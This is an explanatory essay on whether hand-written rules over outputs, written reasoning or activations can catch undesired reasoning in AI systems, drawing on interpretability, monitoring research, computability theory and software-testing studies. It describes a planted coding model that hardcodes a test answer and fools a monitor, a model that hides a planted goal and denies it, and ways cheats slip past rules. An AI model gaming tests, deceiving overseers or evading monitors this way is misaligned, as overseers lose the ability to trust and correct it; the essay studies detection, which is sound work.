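# Can hand-written tests reliably detect undesired internal reasoning in AI systems?

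## What a hand-written test of internal reasoning is

A hand-written test of internal reasoning is a short condition in code meant to catch an AI system reaching its output in an unwanted way. It might be as simple as "raise an alarm if the system does A and B together". Such tests appeal to developers because anyone can read them, while nobody can read the systems themselves. A modern AI system's decision process comes out of training, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that people specify how the models learn but not what they learn. It is not obvious how much a three-line test can reveal about a system with billions of adjustable numbers.

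The research nonprofit FAR.AI gives a small example in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025). A language model is asked to write a Python function that removes every occurrence of a character from a string, and it is given one test case, in which removing "a" from "aba" must give "b". The model writes a function whose only line is `return "b"`, which passes the test case but gives the wrong answer for almost any other string. FAR.AI deliberately built the model to do this, but it is still a convenient example. Suppose a developer wants a rule that catches a coding model while it plans a trick like this.

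### Three places to read

The rule could apply to the output, which here is the finished function. It might raise an alarm if the function returns a constant equal to the expected value in the test case. This rule needs no access to the inside of the model, and it catches `return "b"`. It does not catch a function that returns "b" when the input is "aba" and nonsense otherwise. The developer would need to add another clause for that.

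The rule could instead check the model's written reasoning (also called chain of thought), which is the text many current models produce while working towards an answer. It might trigger an alarm if this text contains both "hardcode" and "test case". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that when models exploit flaws in their training rewards, this text often reveals it explicitly, so checking it could catch more than checking actions alone. The same paper warns that future models may face incentives to hide their reasoning. Written reasoning is also output from the model, and it is not guaranteed to record the computation that determines the answer.

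That computation is the internal reasoning proper, and to read it a rule has to go to the activations. A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Software picks a fragment, appends it, and runs the calculation again. Inside the model, each fragment becomes a long list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between positions in the text, transforms it, and adds the result to what was there before. If h(k) is the list at one position after layer k, then

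h(k) = h(k−1) + whatever layer k adds.

These intermediate numbers are the activations. In the coding example, any trace of a plan to fake the result is in the activations before the model writes the first character of the function.

A developer can easily write a rule on a raw activation, such as "alarm if number 2,071 in layer 15 exceeds 3", but it is hard to say what the rule means. Barez and colleagues describe how single units in a network often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person, so a high value has no single interpretation. Researchers therefore usually read activations with a probe, a small learned detector. To build one, they run the model on labeled examples (say, 1 where it is planning to fake a test and 0 where it is not), store the activations h from one layer, and let an algorithm find weights w and an offset b that make the score w·h + b high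 for the 1s and low for the 0s. Running the probe takes one multiplication per number in h and a sum.

Commenters on *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*, an online essay on finding computation that leaves no outward sign, disagreed about what a high score proves. One held that an accurate probe shows only that something in the activations correlates with the thought in question. Another replied that this is too cautious when the problem is hard enough. Suppose a model is given a very large number, the product of two primes, and a linear probe reliably recovers the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by three. The probe is too simple to factorise anything, so the model must have done nearly all the computation, even if it never represented that remainder as such. This is a good reply for factorisation, but it helps much less with "is planning to fake a test", where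 a probe could score well by detecting a simple correlate, such as the mention of test cases, even if the model had no such plan.

### What makes a test hand-written

Any such test has a quantity it reads, a condition on that quantity, and a response when the condition is met. For the rule on written reasoning, the quantity is the text, the condition is that two phrases both occur in it, and the response might be to halt the run and send it to a reviewer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines monitoring to include the response as well as the detection.

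A test is hand-written if a person chose every part of its condition and can state it. The parts include the phrases, the "and" between them and any threshold. With a learned detector, a person chooses the labelled examples and an algorithm derives the decision rule from them. A developer can print all the weights of a learned probe and still be unable to say when it fires, except that the score must be high.

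A language model used to monitor another model's reasoning is only partly a hand-written test, because a person writes the criteria but the monitor determines whether a passage meets them. It does so by a computation as opaque as the one being examined. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) prints the instructions for one such monitor. They present the coding model as a student and list what to check in its thoughts, namely whether it said it would hardcode outputs for the given inputs, whether it said its solution would be specific to the test cases, and whether it outlined a detailed general solution. The lack of such an outline counts as cheating.

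In FAR.AI's example, the model that wrote `return "b"` added a long justification, calling the answer pragmatic and faithful to the prompt. The monitor, a small model called Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had explicit instructions to watch for hardcoded return values and confident explanations of trivial code. It approved the function anyway and, according to *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, repeated the justification nearly word for word. The rule that compares the returned constant with the expected value would have flagged the function, because it doesn't use the explanation. But it would have missed the "aba" variant above, which a stronger monitoring model might well have recognised even if nobody had thought of it beforehand.

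Some tests combine hand-written rules with learned detectors, and this mixed case matters a good deal for activations. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a system in which people write logical rules over the readings of learned detectors, each tuned to an element of behaviour such as making a threat or acquiring payment information. A later section covers how it performed. In the coding example, such a rule might be "alarm if the reading for *refers to the expected value* and the reading for *writes a fixed answer* are both above 0.8". A person can fully state the rule's logic but not what makes either reading go up. Only the logic is therefore hand-written, and the rule inherits any mistakes the detectors make.

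### When reasoning is undesired

Reasoning is undesired when the people responsible for a system would reject it if they could see it, even if they would accept the output. For example, `return "b"` is correct on the single test case, but the reasoning behind it may still be unacceptable.

One reason to reject a model's route to an answer is that it will fail elsewhere. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Fingers are a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training and test photographs but not in general. The same review describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, by using Fourier transforms, which break a signal down into waves. Researchers worked out the method only afterwards. No person would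 add that way, but the method works. A test that flagged every unfamiliar computation would flag this one too, so whoever writes a test has to know in advance which unfamiliar routes are bad.

The other reason to call reasoning undesired is that it serves an aim nobody gave the system. FAR.AI planted a harmless version of such an aim in a model, which worked the word "incidentally" into its answers to physics questions. When asked about an electronic component, the model picked the right option out of four and used the word in its response. It denied having any hidden goal under aggressive questioning and admitted to one only when given a password. Grading its answers for correctness would not have revealed the goal. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that results on a finite set of test questions do not establish which mechanism produced them.

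The boundary is unclear even in the coding example. A model may write that it could hardcode the answer to the test case but that the user clearly wants a general function, and then write one. The phrase rule would flag that text. This is a false alarm if the developer objects only to the model deciding to hardcode the answer, but not if the developer also objects to the model considering it. The rule as written does not distinguish considering the trick from deciding to use it.

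### Counting the errors

A test's miss rate is the share of bad cases it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. A rule with a yes-or-no answer has one miss rate and one false alarm rate. A probe gives a score, so a person must choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

Researchers often compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the bad case scores higher in three of the four pairings of a bad case with a harmless one, so the AUROC is 0.75.

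None of these figures depends on how common bad cases are, which makes them easy to misread. Suppose a coding model completes 1,000,000 runs and fakes the result in 100 of them. A test that catches 95% of the bad runs and flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag 95 bad runs and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
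| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,094 alarms, 95 (0.94%) are true, although the test's AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.97. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to drop from one in a hundred to roughly one in 10,500. If instead one run in a hundred were bad, about half of the original test's alarms would be true, with 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. So a detector that performs well on a research benchmark, where bad and harmless examples often come in similar numbers, can be close to useless on ordinary traffic.

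Running a second test on the flagged cases helps if the two tests make their mistakes independently. A second test with the same error rates would then leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. Two phrase rules written by one person after looking at the same few transcripts are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

### Reliable for which purpose

How accurate a test must be depends on what happens after an alarm. In some settings an alarm only prompts a person to look. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with testing AI agents in closed environments, notes that an alert can lead to closer observation without stopping the run, and that high-risk runs may justify flagging more uncertain events even though this makes more work for the evaluators. The false alarm rate then determines how much of that work is wasted. At five minutes per alarm, evaluators in the example above would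 spend a little over 840 hours reading to find 95 bad runs. A laboratory might accept that for a rare and grave fault, but hardly for sloppy code. Developers could also ignore or disable alarms that seem false, "to disastrous effect", as Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy warned in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017).

Stronger responses need better evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes shutdown only when egregious behaviour is detected with confidence, and a more detailed audit when a case is merely suspicious.

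When a release depends on the test, the miss rate matters most. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies test a system for dangerous capabilities before even their own staff may use it, and make that use conditional on the results. If a developer treats a test of internal reasoning in the same way, a test that finds nothing becomes the evidence for going ahead. Even a miss rate of 5% can be too high for this, because the misses of a hand-written rule are seldom independent. If they were independent, 5% would be low enough, since a model that fakes results at all will probably do so many times, and the chance of missing a hundred bad runs in a row would be effectively zero. But if the rule has no clause for the model's way of faking results, it will miss every one of those runs. A miss rate measured on known tricks puts no limit on how often the rule will miss an unknown one.

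A developer can make testing safer by using a one-sided test, which never passes a bad case but rejects some harmless ones. Theoretical work is needed to determine whether anyone can construct such a test for a system far more complex than the test itself.

### Tripwires

The idea of testing an AI's reasoning this way goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses "tripwires", diagnostic tests that shut a system down on signs of danger and may be run without its knowledge. A summary of the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists three kinds. Behavioural tripwires detect attempts to escape a confined environment, ability tripwires react to new or fast-growing skills, and content tripwires monitor internal processing, for instance for a change in how the system represents its final values. *Superintelligence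 13*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, adds that developers might combine tripwires with "honey pots", temptations that lead a bad system to give itself away. Bostrom thought these methods useful mainly during development and alongside other safeguards, since an advanced system might get around a tripwire in ways its makers had not foreseen.

The meaning of "tripwire" has since shifted. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses it for levels of capability that should govern key decisions about a system, which is closer to Bostrom's ability tests than to any test that examines a system's plans.

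In 2017, Babcock and colleagues discussed the content tripwire, which they called "semantic", and compared it to the `assert` statement in programming, which stops a program when a stated condition is false. They added that the AI should not be able to read the test in its own memory and work out how to evade it. But they thought nobody could yet design what semantic tripwires should check, because the algorithms of such AI systems mostly did not exist. For language models the algorithms now exist, but the comparison with `assert` is imperfect because training produced them. A programmer who writes `assert balance >= 0` chose the variable and knows that it holds a sum of money, whereas no one chose what number 2,071 in layer 15 would represent.

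## What theory says about a simple test of a more complex system

The main argument against hand-written tests of internal reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different mechanisms can carry out one kind of unwanted reasoning.
2. A short test recognises only the mechanisms its author foresaw.
3. Therefore some unwanted reasoning passes the test.

The coding model from the previous section, which faked a function for removing a character from a string, shows how this can happen. A developer who has seen `return "b"`, and has thought of the variant that first checks for "aba", might notice that both contain a constant and write a broader rule that raises an alarm if the function contains any number or any quoted text other than the empty string. A function that consists of `return max(s)`, where s is the string, evades this rule. In Python, `max` picks the character that comes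 last in alphabetical order, which for "aba" is "b". The function therefore passes the test case without containing a constant, but it is wrong for almost every other string.

The premise about many mechanisms is hard to dispute. A programmer can write any program in endlessly many ways that give the same outputs, and a network with billions of adjustable numbers also leaves a lot of room for different mechanisms. The premise about foresight is easier to dispute, because a test sometimes catches things its author never imagined. The conclusion is only that some mechanism would pass the test, not that training will ever produce one. If the model only ever cheats by writing constants, the developer's rule catches every case. How often systems fail in ways that nobody listed is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

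### A step that every mechanism shares

The best reply to the argument is that a test need not cover every mechanism if all of them share a step that it can detect. In the coding example, a plausible shared step is the model's choice to match what the test case expects and ignore what the task describes. The model makes this choice whether it writes `return "b"`, the "aba" variant or `return max(s)`. A test that detected the choice would catch `max(s)` even if its author had never thought of `max`. Only the internal reasoning could confirm the choice, since a model that had honestly misread the task might write the same line.

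This works only if the step occurs in every bad mechanism and is rare in harmless ones. An honest model may also compare its function's result with the expected value to check its work, so a test that flags any such comparison will flag careful runs too. The harmful and harmless cases differ in what the model does with the comparison, which is probably harder to read from activations than the comparison itself.

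The most convincing evidence for a shared step would be a proof that the undesired reasoning is impossible without it. Such proofs exist for some mathematical tasks, but nobody has defined "planning to fake a test" precisely enough to prove much about it. Without a proof, the evidence has to come from experiments. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, includes a deliberately simple example. A model predicts what a camera will show, and one unit in its network seems to represent the belief that a person is in front of the camera. Researchers could check that switching the unit on leads to human faces in the predicted picture, and that the unit tends to fire when they would expect a person to be there. ARC doesn't expect real networks to be this tidy.

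To support the claim that the mechanisms share a step, researchers would have to repeat both checks for every mechanism they know. In each one, they would suppress the step and see whether the behaviour disappears. Other people who have not seen the test would then build new mechanisms to try it on. A single mechanism that still produces the behaviour with the step suppressed would refute the claim. Success would be less conclusive, because it would cover only the mechanisms that somebody thought to build. Whether deception has a shared internal signature of this kind is an open experimental question, and the section on learned detectors returns to it.

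### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Behaviour here means the outputs a program produces, regardless of how it produces them. The result seems to rule out general tests of any length, not just short ones.

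The usual proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program `halts(p, i)` could do this. Then one could write a program d that takes the text of any program p, computes `halts(p, p)`, and loops forever if the answer is yes or stops if the answer is no. Given its own text as input, d would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so `halts` cannot exist.

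Now suppose that someone has a perfect checker for the coding task, `correct(f)`, which determines whether any function f removes characters properly. To find out whether a program q stops on an input i, one writes this function:

```
def t(s, c):
    q(i)
    return s.replace(c, "")
```

The function t runs q on i, discards the result, and then removes the character c from the string s. If q stops on i, t is a correct (if slow) solution. If q runs forever, t never returns, so it is not a solution. Computing `correct(t)` would therefore reveal whether q stops on i. Since no program can determine this for every q and i, the perfect checker cannot exist.

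The same argument works for properties other than removing characters. The last line can be any code that has the property, provided that a program that never returns anything lacks it. If a program that never returns anything has the property, the argument works for the opposite property. The difficulty remains even without endless loops, because Rice proved a version of the theorem for programs that always return an answer.

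The theorem applies directly to rules that check the coding model's output. The functions the model writes are ordinary programs, so no rule can sort all possible functions into correct and incorrect ones. The theorem's consequences for tests of internal reasoning are much less clear.

Rice's theorem is about methods that must work for all programs. Rice added that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions". Anyone who reads `return max(s)` can see that it is wrong, and a developer has to check only one model. But the test has to work on millions of different runs of that model, and preferably on its successor as well.

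The theorem also concerns only what a program does, so two programs that produce the same outputs either both have a property of the kind Rice considered or both lack it. Two such programs may differ in whether they contain undesired reasoning, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. However, many questions about the inside of a program are undecidable for similar reasons. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it will ever reach a certain line. If there were one, a person could put that line directly after `q(i)` and solve the halting problem again.

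Another limit matters more for language models. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each fragment of text and then stops. If the text also has a maximum length, the number of possible inputs is finite, and in principle someone could run the model on all of them and inspect every activation. With 50,000 possible fragments and a prompt of 1,000 fragments, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, so the task is possible in Rice's sense but far too large to carry out. The useful question for a bounded system is whether a test can be accurate with a practical amount of computation, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on that.

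Finally, Rice's theorem rules out tests that are always right in both directions. It does not rule out one-sided tests.

### Tests that err on one side

A one-sided test never passes a bad case. A test that rejects everything meets this standard, so a one-sided test's usefulness depends on how many harmless cases it passes.

Type checkers are probably the most successful one-sided tests in everyday use. A type checker examines a program before it runs and rejects it unless it can establish that every operation will receive the right kind of data, for example that the program will never try to divide a number by a list. OpenDSA, an online computer science textbook, calls a type system safe if it rejects all incorrect programs, and notes that a safe system must sometimes reject programs that would run well. This is essentially because a checker that rejected all the incorrect programs and no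 others would be deciding a property of their behaviour, which Rice's theorem rules out.

*Ill-Typed Programs Don't Evaluate* gives a one-line example that many type systems reject: `if true then 1 else (1, 1)`. This program always returns 1 because the second branch never runs. But a typical type checker doesn't determine which branch will run. It requires both to have the same type, and here one is a number and the other is a pair of numbers.

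Wrongly rejecting correct programs can be more annoying when the programs are larger. The compiler for the programming language Rust checks which parts of a program may use a piece of memory at the same time. The Rust documentation shows a short program that it calls "clearly correct" but that the compiler rejects. A function in this program takes exclusive access to an object for a moment and returns read-only access. The compiler treats the access as exclusive for as long as anything uses the returned read-only access, so it rejects a second reader that would do no harm. Another page explains that the rules are much coarser than the behaviour they protect, and calls this mostly acceptable because programmers would otherwise spend too much time explaining their programs to the compiler.

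Programmers can accept this because they can rewrite a rejected program until it passes. Language designers also choose the rules so that most useful programs pass easily. Neither advantage carries over to a trained network, because nobody designed it to pass a checker and a developer cannot rewrite its activations the way a programmer rewrites code. The developer can discard the run or train the model until it passes, but training it to pass creates a problem that a later section covers.

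In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a one-sided test for computations far harder to judge than a type error. He worried that an AI trying to predict people might build models so detailed that the models would themselves be people. The AI might then create and destroy millions of people just by considering and discarding hypotheses. He suggested running only those models that a "nonperson predicate" has cleared. The predicate returns 1 for any person and either 0 or 1 for anything else, so a 0 proves that a model is not a person, but a 1 leaves the question open.

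With this design, developers need to understand only some class of things that definitely are not people, rather than exactly what a person is. They can also combine predicates, because a 0 from any one of them is enough to clear a model. If three predicates each independently clear half of the harmless models, together they clear 87.5%. But a single faulty predicate is enough to let a person through. Adding clauses to an ordinary alarm rule has the opposite effect, since each extra way to trigger the alarm reduces misses and adds false alarms.

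Yudkowsky hoped that simple predicates would quickly clear the vast majority of the models an AI needs, but he had no nontrivial predicate to offer. A model of planetary orbits is easy to clear, but a cautious predicate will reject the detailed models that would be most useful to an AI for predicting people. The false alarms may therefore fall on the most useful models, and an average rejection rate would not show this.

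In the coding example, a developer could also use a one-sided test that approves a function only if its text is exactly `return s.replace(c, "")` or appears on a list of solutions that somebody has proved correct. This test will never approve `max(s)`, but it will reject every correct solution that is not on the list. The developer's earlier rule against constants might also have seemed one-sided, because it was broad and caught every cheat anyone had seen, but nobody had proved that it would catch every possible cheat. For internal reasoning, nobody has proved that any useful class of activations contains no plan to fake a test, so there is nothing to put on the list.

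### The Fermat test

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat primality test as its central example of a short test for hidden structure. Mathematicians understand the test's failures completely. A prime number has no factors except 1 and itself. Finding the factors of a number with hundreds of digits can be infeasible, but primes have a property that a computer can check quickly. If n is prime and a is a smaller whole number, dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. The test picks a value for a, called the base, and passes n if the remainder is a.

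The number n = 341 is 11 × 31, so it should fail. With base 2, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. Then 2³⁴⁰ = (2¹⁰)³⁴ also leaves 1, and 2³⁴¹ leaves 2, the same as the base, so 341 passes. With base 3, the remainder is 168 instead of 3, so 341 fails.

A developer could add a clause requiring a number to pass with base 3 as well as base 2. This rules out 341, but no number of extra bases rules out 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. If p is a prime that does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For the factors 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and 560 is a multiple of each. So if a shares no factor with 561, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and therefore also when divided by 561. Then a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a, so 561 passes. In this form of the test, 561 also passes with bases that do share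 a factor with it.

Mathematicians call such numbers Carmichael numbers. They have no repeated prime factor, and for every prime factor p, the number p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime also satisfies this last condition, because its only prime factor is itself. A number can therefore pass the Fermat test for two different reasons, with the same result. The test also errs in the opposite direction from a type checker. No prime fails it, so every alarm is correct, but a number that passes may still be composite.

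Carmichael numbers are rare. There are seven below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, so the test is nearly always right on randomly chosen numbers. ARC points out that this helps little if someone uses the test to search for a number with another property that is rare among primes. Suppose a program searches for a number above 5 that ends in 5 and passes with every base. No prime fits, because all such numbers are divisible by 5, but the search will still return 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17. An error rate measured on random cases can be very misleading when something selects for cases that pass.

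The Miller-Rabin test repairs the Fermat test with another fact about primes. If n is an odd prime, a number's square can leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n only if the number itself leaves 1 or n − 1. So when aⁿ⁻¹ leaves 1, the test keeps halving the exponent until the remainder is no longer 1 or the exponent is odd. For n = 561 and base 2, 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ both leave 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. The square of 67 leaves 1 (67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1), but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 is not prime. For any odd number that is not prime, at least three quarters of bases show that it is not, so ten randomly chosen bases all miss it less than once in a million times.

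This repair works because mathematicians understood exactly how numbers get past the Fermat test, and could prove that the new test catches every kind of composite number. ARC notes that people knew the Fermat test for many years before anyone found the stronger tests in the 1970s, and sees no obvious way to turn the old test into one of the new ones automatically. A developer whose rule has missed one kind of faked result is like someone who has just discovered that 341 passes the Fermat test. One more clause may fix the rule, but the developer has no theory to tell whether there is also a counterpart to 561 that the clause would miss.

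### Can two mechanisms always be told apart?

ARC studies prime numbers as an analogy for a problem with sensors. Suppose an AI predicts what cameras will show after each possible action, then picks an action for which it predicts smiling people. The prediction may look good because the people will be happy, or because the action will tamper with the cameras. In the analogy, passing the Fermat test corresponds to smiling faces on camera, primes to happy people, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. ARC would like to detect tampering by recognizing that a different mechanism inside the AI leads to the prediction. It therefore asks whether two clearly distinct mechanisms with the same visible result can always be told apart efficiently.

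Nobody knows whether clearly distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently. At the time of the post, ARC had no example of two that couldn't be by any known method. The closest case was prime numbers, which have good tests. It also seems odd that a hidden structure could affect a system's output without leaving a detectable trace.

However, such a claim would have to hold for every possible computation, including in number theory, and ARC considered it too striking to believe just because nobody had found a counterexample. It is hard even to look for one without an exact definition of "distinct mechanisms". ARC also gives an example that weakens the intuition about traces. One can calculate the determinant of a table of numbers to learn that two groups of items can be matched up completely, without ever finding the matching. ARC guessed that there is perhaps a 20% chance that some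 formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

A test that tells two mechanisms apart may also exist but be too hard to find, as an efficient test for primes was for centuries. If no efficient test exists at all, ARC argues that research into the inner workings of networks would face the same obstacle as hand-written rules, since understanding a network doesn't help if no feasible calculation separates the two cases. In some sense, the AI itself could not compute whether it was tampering with the cameras.

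Even a favourable answer would not give developers a hand-written test, because ARC is looking for any efficient method, including one that an algorithm finds and no person understands. In its related search for explanations of a model's behaviour, ARC considers explanations with as many parameters as the model itself (175 billion for the language model GPT-3) and accepts that these are much too large for a person to understand. Finding a three-line rule is a far more demanding goal. A large learned detector may easily distinguish some mechanisms that no hand-written test could.

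One of ARC's fallback plans resembles the idea of a shared step. Developers could make the sensors so robust that nobody could tamper with them by accident. Any process that proposed an action to defeat them would then have to be aiming at tampering, and perhaps a test could detect that aim even if the predicted results of good and bad actions were indistinguishable. ARC thinks this last step is the main difficulty, because a process might find successful plans without distinguishing how they succeed. But the prime number example does not easily carry over to this case, which modestly supports the shared-step reply. It also suggests that testing reasoning is more promising for faults that require sustained effort than for faults that can happen by luck.

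### Filters weaker than the model

Cryptography has produced a firmer negative result for a related kind of test. Developers often place a filter in front of a language model to stop dangerous prompts, or behind it to stop dangerous answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies whether such filters can always work.

Their main theorem, on prompt filters, assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. The filter's makers may try out prompts on the model while they build the filter, but the filter in use does not have full access to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. There must be many different innocent prompts, and the filter must let them through with high probability, since otherwise it could reject everything. The theorem also makes the cryptographic assumption that there are problems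 nobody can solve in much less than a set amount of computation.

Under these assumptions, there are models and harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) emphasize the condition that the filter uses substantially less compute than the model it guards. This condition is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would take a lot of compute and, as Ball and colleagues point out, somebody would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result in which the model cooperates with a malicious user, for example by sharing a secret key, and even much more powerful filters fail.

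The result for output filters holds even if the filter computes for longer than the model does. For any model, there is another that runs about as fast and gives answers that are harmful by some standard, but that no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. The result assumes that neither the model nor the filter has direct access to the standard of harm, which makes it less alarming. If harm is easy to recognise in an answer, building an output filter is trivial, as Ball and colleagues note.

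These are all statements about what can exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their argument is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop every attack, but it isn't evidence that filters often fail on the models people use. The theorem gives no miss rate for filters on any of those models.

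*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (ICLR 2026) concludes that developers cannot achieve safety with filters external to a model's architecture and weights. A rule that checks written reasoning is probably such a filter, since it checks text the model outputs. A rule that checks activations is not an external filter, so the theorem does not settle whether it can work.

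There is some reason to expect a test that uses little compute to do better when it reads the model's internals. The theorem relies on the filter having too little compute to perform the model's computation. A test that reads activations does not have to repeat this computation, because the model has already done it, as in the factorisation example from the previous section. But the test has to recognise the result in whatever form the model stores it, and training, not the author of the test, determines that form.

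## How hand-written checks have performed in conventional software

Programmers have written checks into their own software since the early days of computing, and several researchers have counted how many faults such checks catch. Conventional software is easier to check than a neural network because somebody designed it, its variables have names, and people can read the code to see what it does. If hand-written checks often fail even in conventional software, they will probably do worse on a neural network's activations.

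### Assertions

In 1949, Alan Turing presented a short paper in Cambridge called *Checking a Large Routine*. He suggested that a programmer should supply definite assertions about a program, which another person could check one at a time and which together would show that the program was right. He compared this to checking a long addition, where having the total for each column lets the checker verify the columns separately instead of redoing the whole sum.

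Robert Floyd turned this idea into a systematic method in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967). He attached a condition to each connection in a program's flowchart, then showed for each step that if the condition before it holds, the condition after it holds too. Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), gave rules for doing the same with the text of a program. Computer scientists now usually write his basic statement as

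{P} S {R},

which means that if P is true before the code S runs, and S finishes, then R is true afterwards. For example, {x ≥ 0} y = x + 1 {y ≥ 1} is true for every whole number x, and nobody has to run the code to establish it.

Proofs of this kind take a lot of work for a large program, so most programmers use assertions in a weaker way. They put the condition into the code, and the computer checks it during each run. The line `assert y >= 1` stops the program if y is less than 1. If the program continues, that shows only that y was at least 1 when the line was executed on that run.

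Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1969 that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. His example was a machine that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, so trying them all at 20 microseconds per multiplication would take more than 11,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can adequately test such a machine as a black box, and that people have to use what they know about its structure. A run-time check uses some of this knowledge, since it can examine a value in the middle of a calculation, but it covers only the runs that happen and the values the programmer thought to check.

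### Knowing what is right

A check needs an independent way to tell a right result from a wrong one, which software testers call an oracle. Elaine Weyuker pointed out in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) that many programs have no oracle, or none that is practical to use. People often write a program because they don't know the answer. Without an oracle, a tester can compare the program's output with that of a second program that somebody else wrote for the same task. A tester can also look for results that cannot be right, even if nobody knows the right one.

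A popular programming exercise, the "3n+1" problem, shows what such partial checks can do. A chain starts at any positive whole number and ends when it reaches 1. An even number is followed by half its value, and an odd number by three times its value plus one. The chain from 3 is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which has a length of 8. The program receives two numbers and must find the length of the longest chain that starts anywhere from one to the other, so for 1 and 3 the answer is 8. Without solving the problem again, a programmer can check that the answer is at least 1. They can also run the program again with the inputs swapped and check that the answer stays the same, but a wrong answer can pass both checks.

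For many tasks, even a partial check is hard to find. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) wanted to measure how well run-time checks work on programs submitted to the Online Judge, a website that sets programming problems and marks the answers automatically. But "astonishingly" often, he could not formulate a sensible check. When a program only answers yes or no, the only check may be that its output is one of those two words.

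The oracle problem is especially severe for tests of internal reasoning. To check whether a rule detects "is planning to fake a test", a developer needs some other way to find out when the model is planning this, and the final function alone isn't enough to tell. Researchers often deal with this problem by planting the behaviour, as FAR.AI did with the model that wrote `return "b"`. They then know what the test should find, but only for the fault they planted.

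### An experiment with 24 programmers

*The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall, 1990) provides the most detailed evidence on how well people write checks. In the study, 24 graduate students added checks to eight programs that had been written separately for the same task, deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. All eight gave the right answer on more than 99% of test inputs, but earlier work had revealed 20 faults in them. Three students worked on each program, so there were 60 chances for a student to find a known fault.

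Each student first wrote checks using only the specification, the document that describes what the program must do. The student then received one of the programs and added more checks after reading its code.

The checks detected a known fault in 6 of the 60 cases. The students found known faults in another 9 cases by reading the code while they prepared their checks. In the other 45 cases, or 75%, neither method found the fault. Only 11 of the 24 students wrote a check that detected a fault, which suggests that skill at writing checks varies a lot even among people with similar training. The material the students worked from also mattered, since only 4 of the 34 checks that detected something came from the specification alone.

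These numbers are low partly because the task was hard. A program that is more than 99% reliable has few obvious faults left, and it is difficult to write a check for a rare fault without knowing what the fault is. The experiment is weak evidence for any exact miss rate, because the sample was small and the 60 cases were not independent (three students faced each fault). But a developer who writes a test for rare bad reasoning in an otherwise good model faces much the same problem as these students, except that the developer has no readable code.

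Leveson and colleagues examined why checks that might have worked did not. Some students had checked the wrong thing, such as a variable that the fault did not affect. Others had chosen a suitable condition but put it where it could not catch the error. Some checks reused part of the original program to work out the correct answer. If that part contained the fault, the check produced the same wrong answer as the program and missed the error. For the 3n+1 problem, this would be like checking the length of a chain by calling the program's own function for chain lengths.

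Many of the checks also signalled errors that did not exist, and some students introduced new faults into the programs while adding checks. Such problems can arise because a check is itself code, and the person who wrote it may have misunderstood the task.

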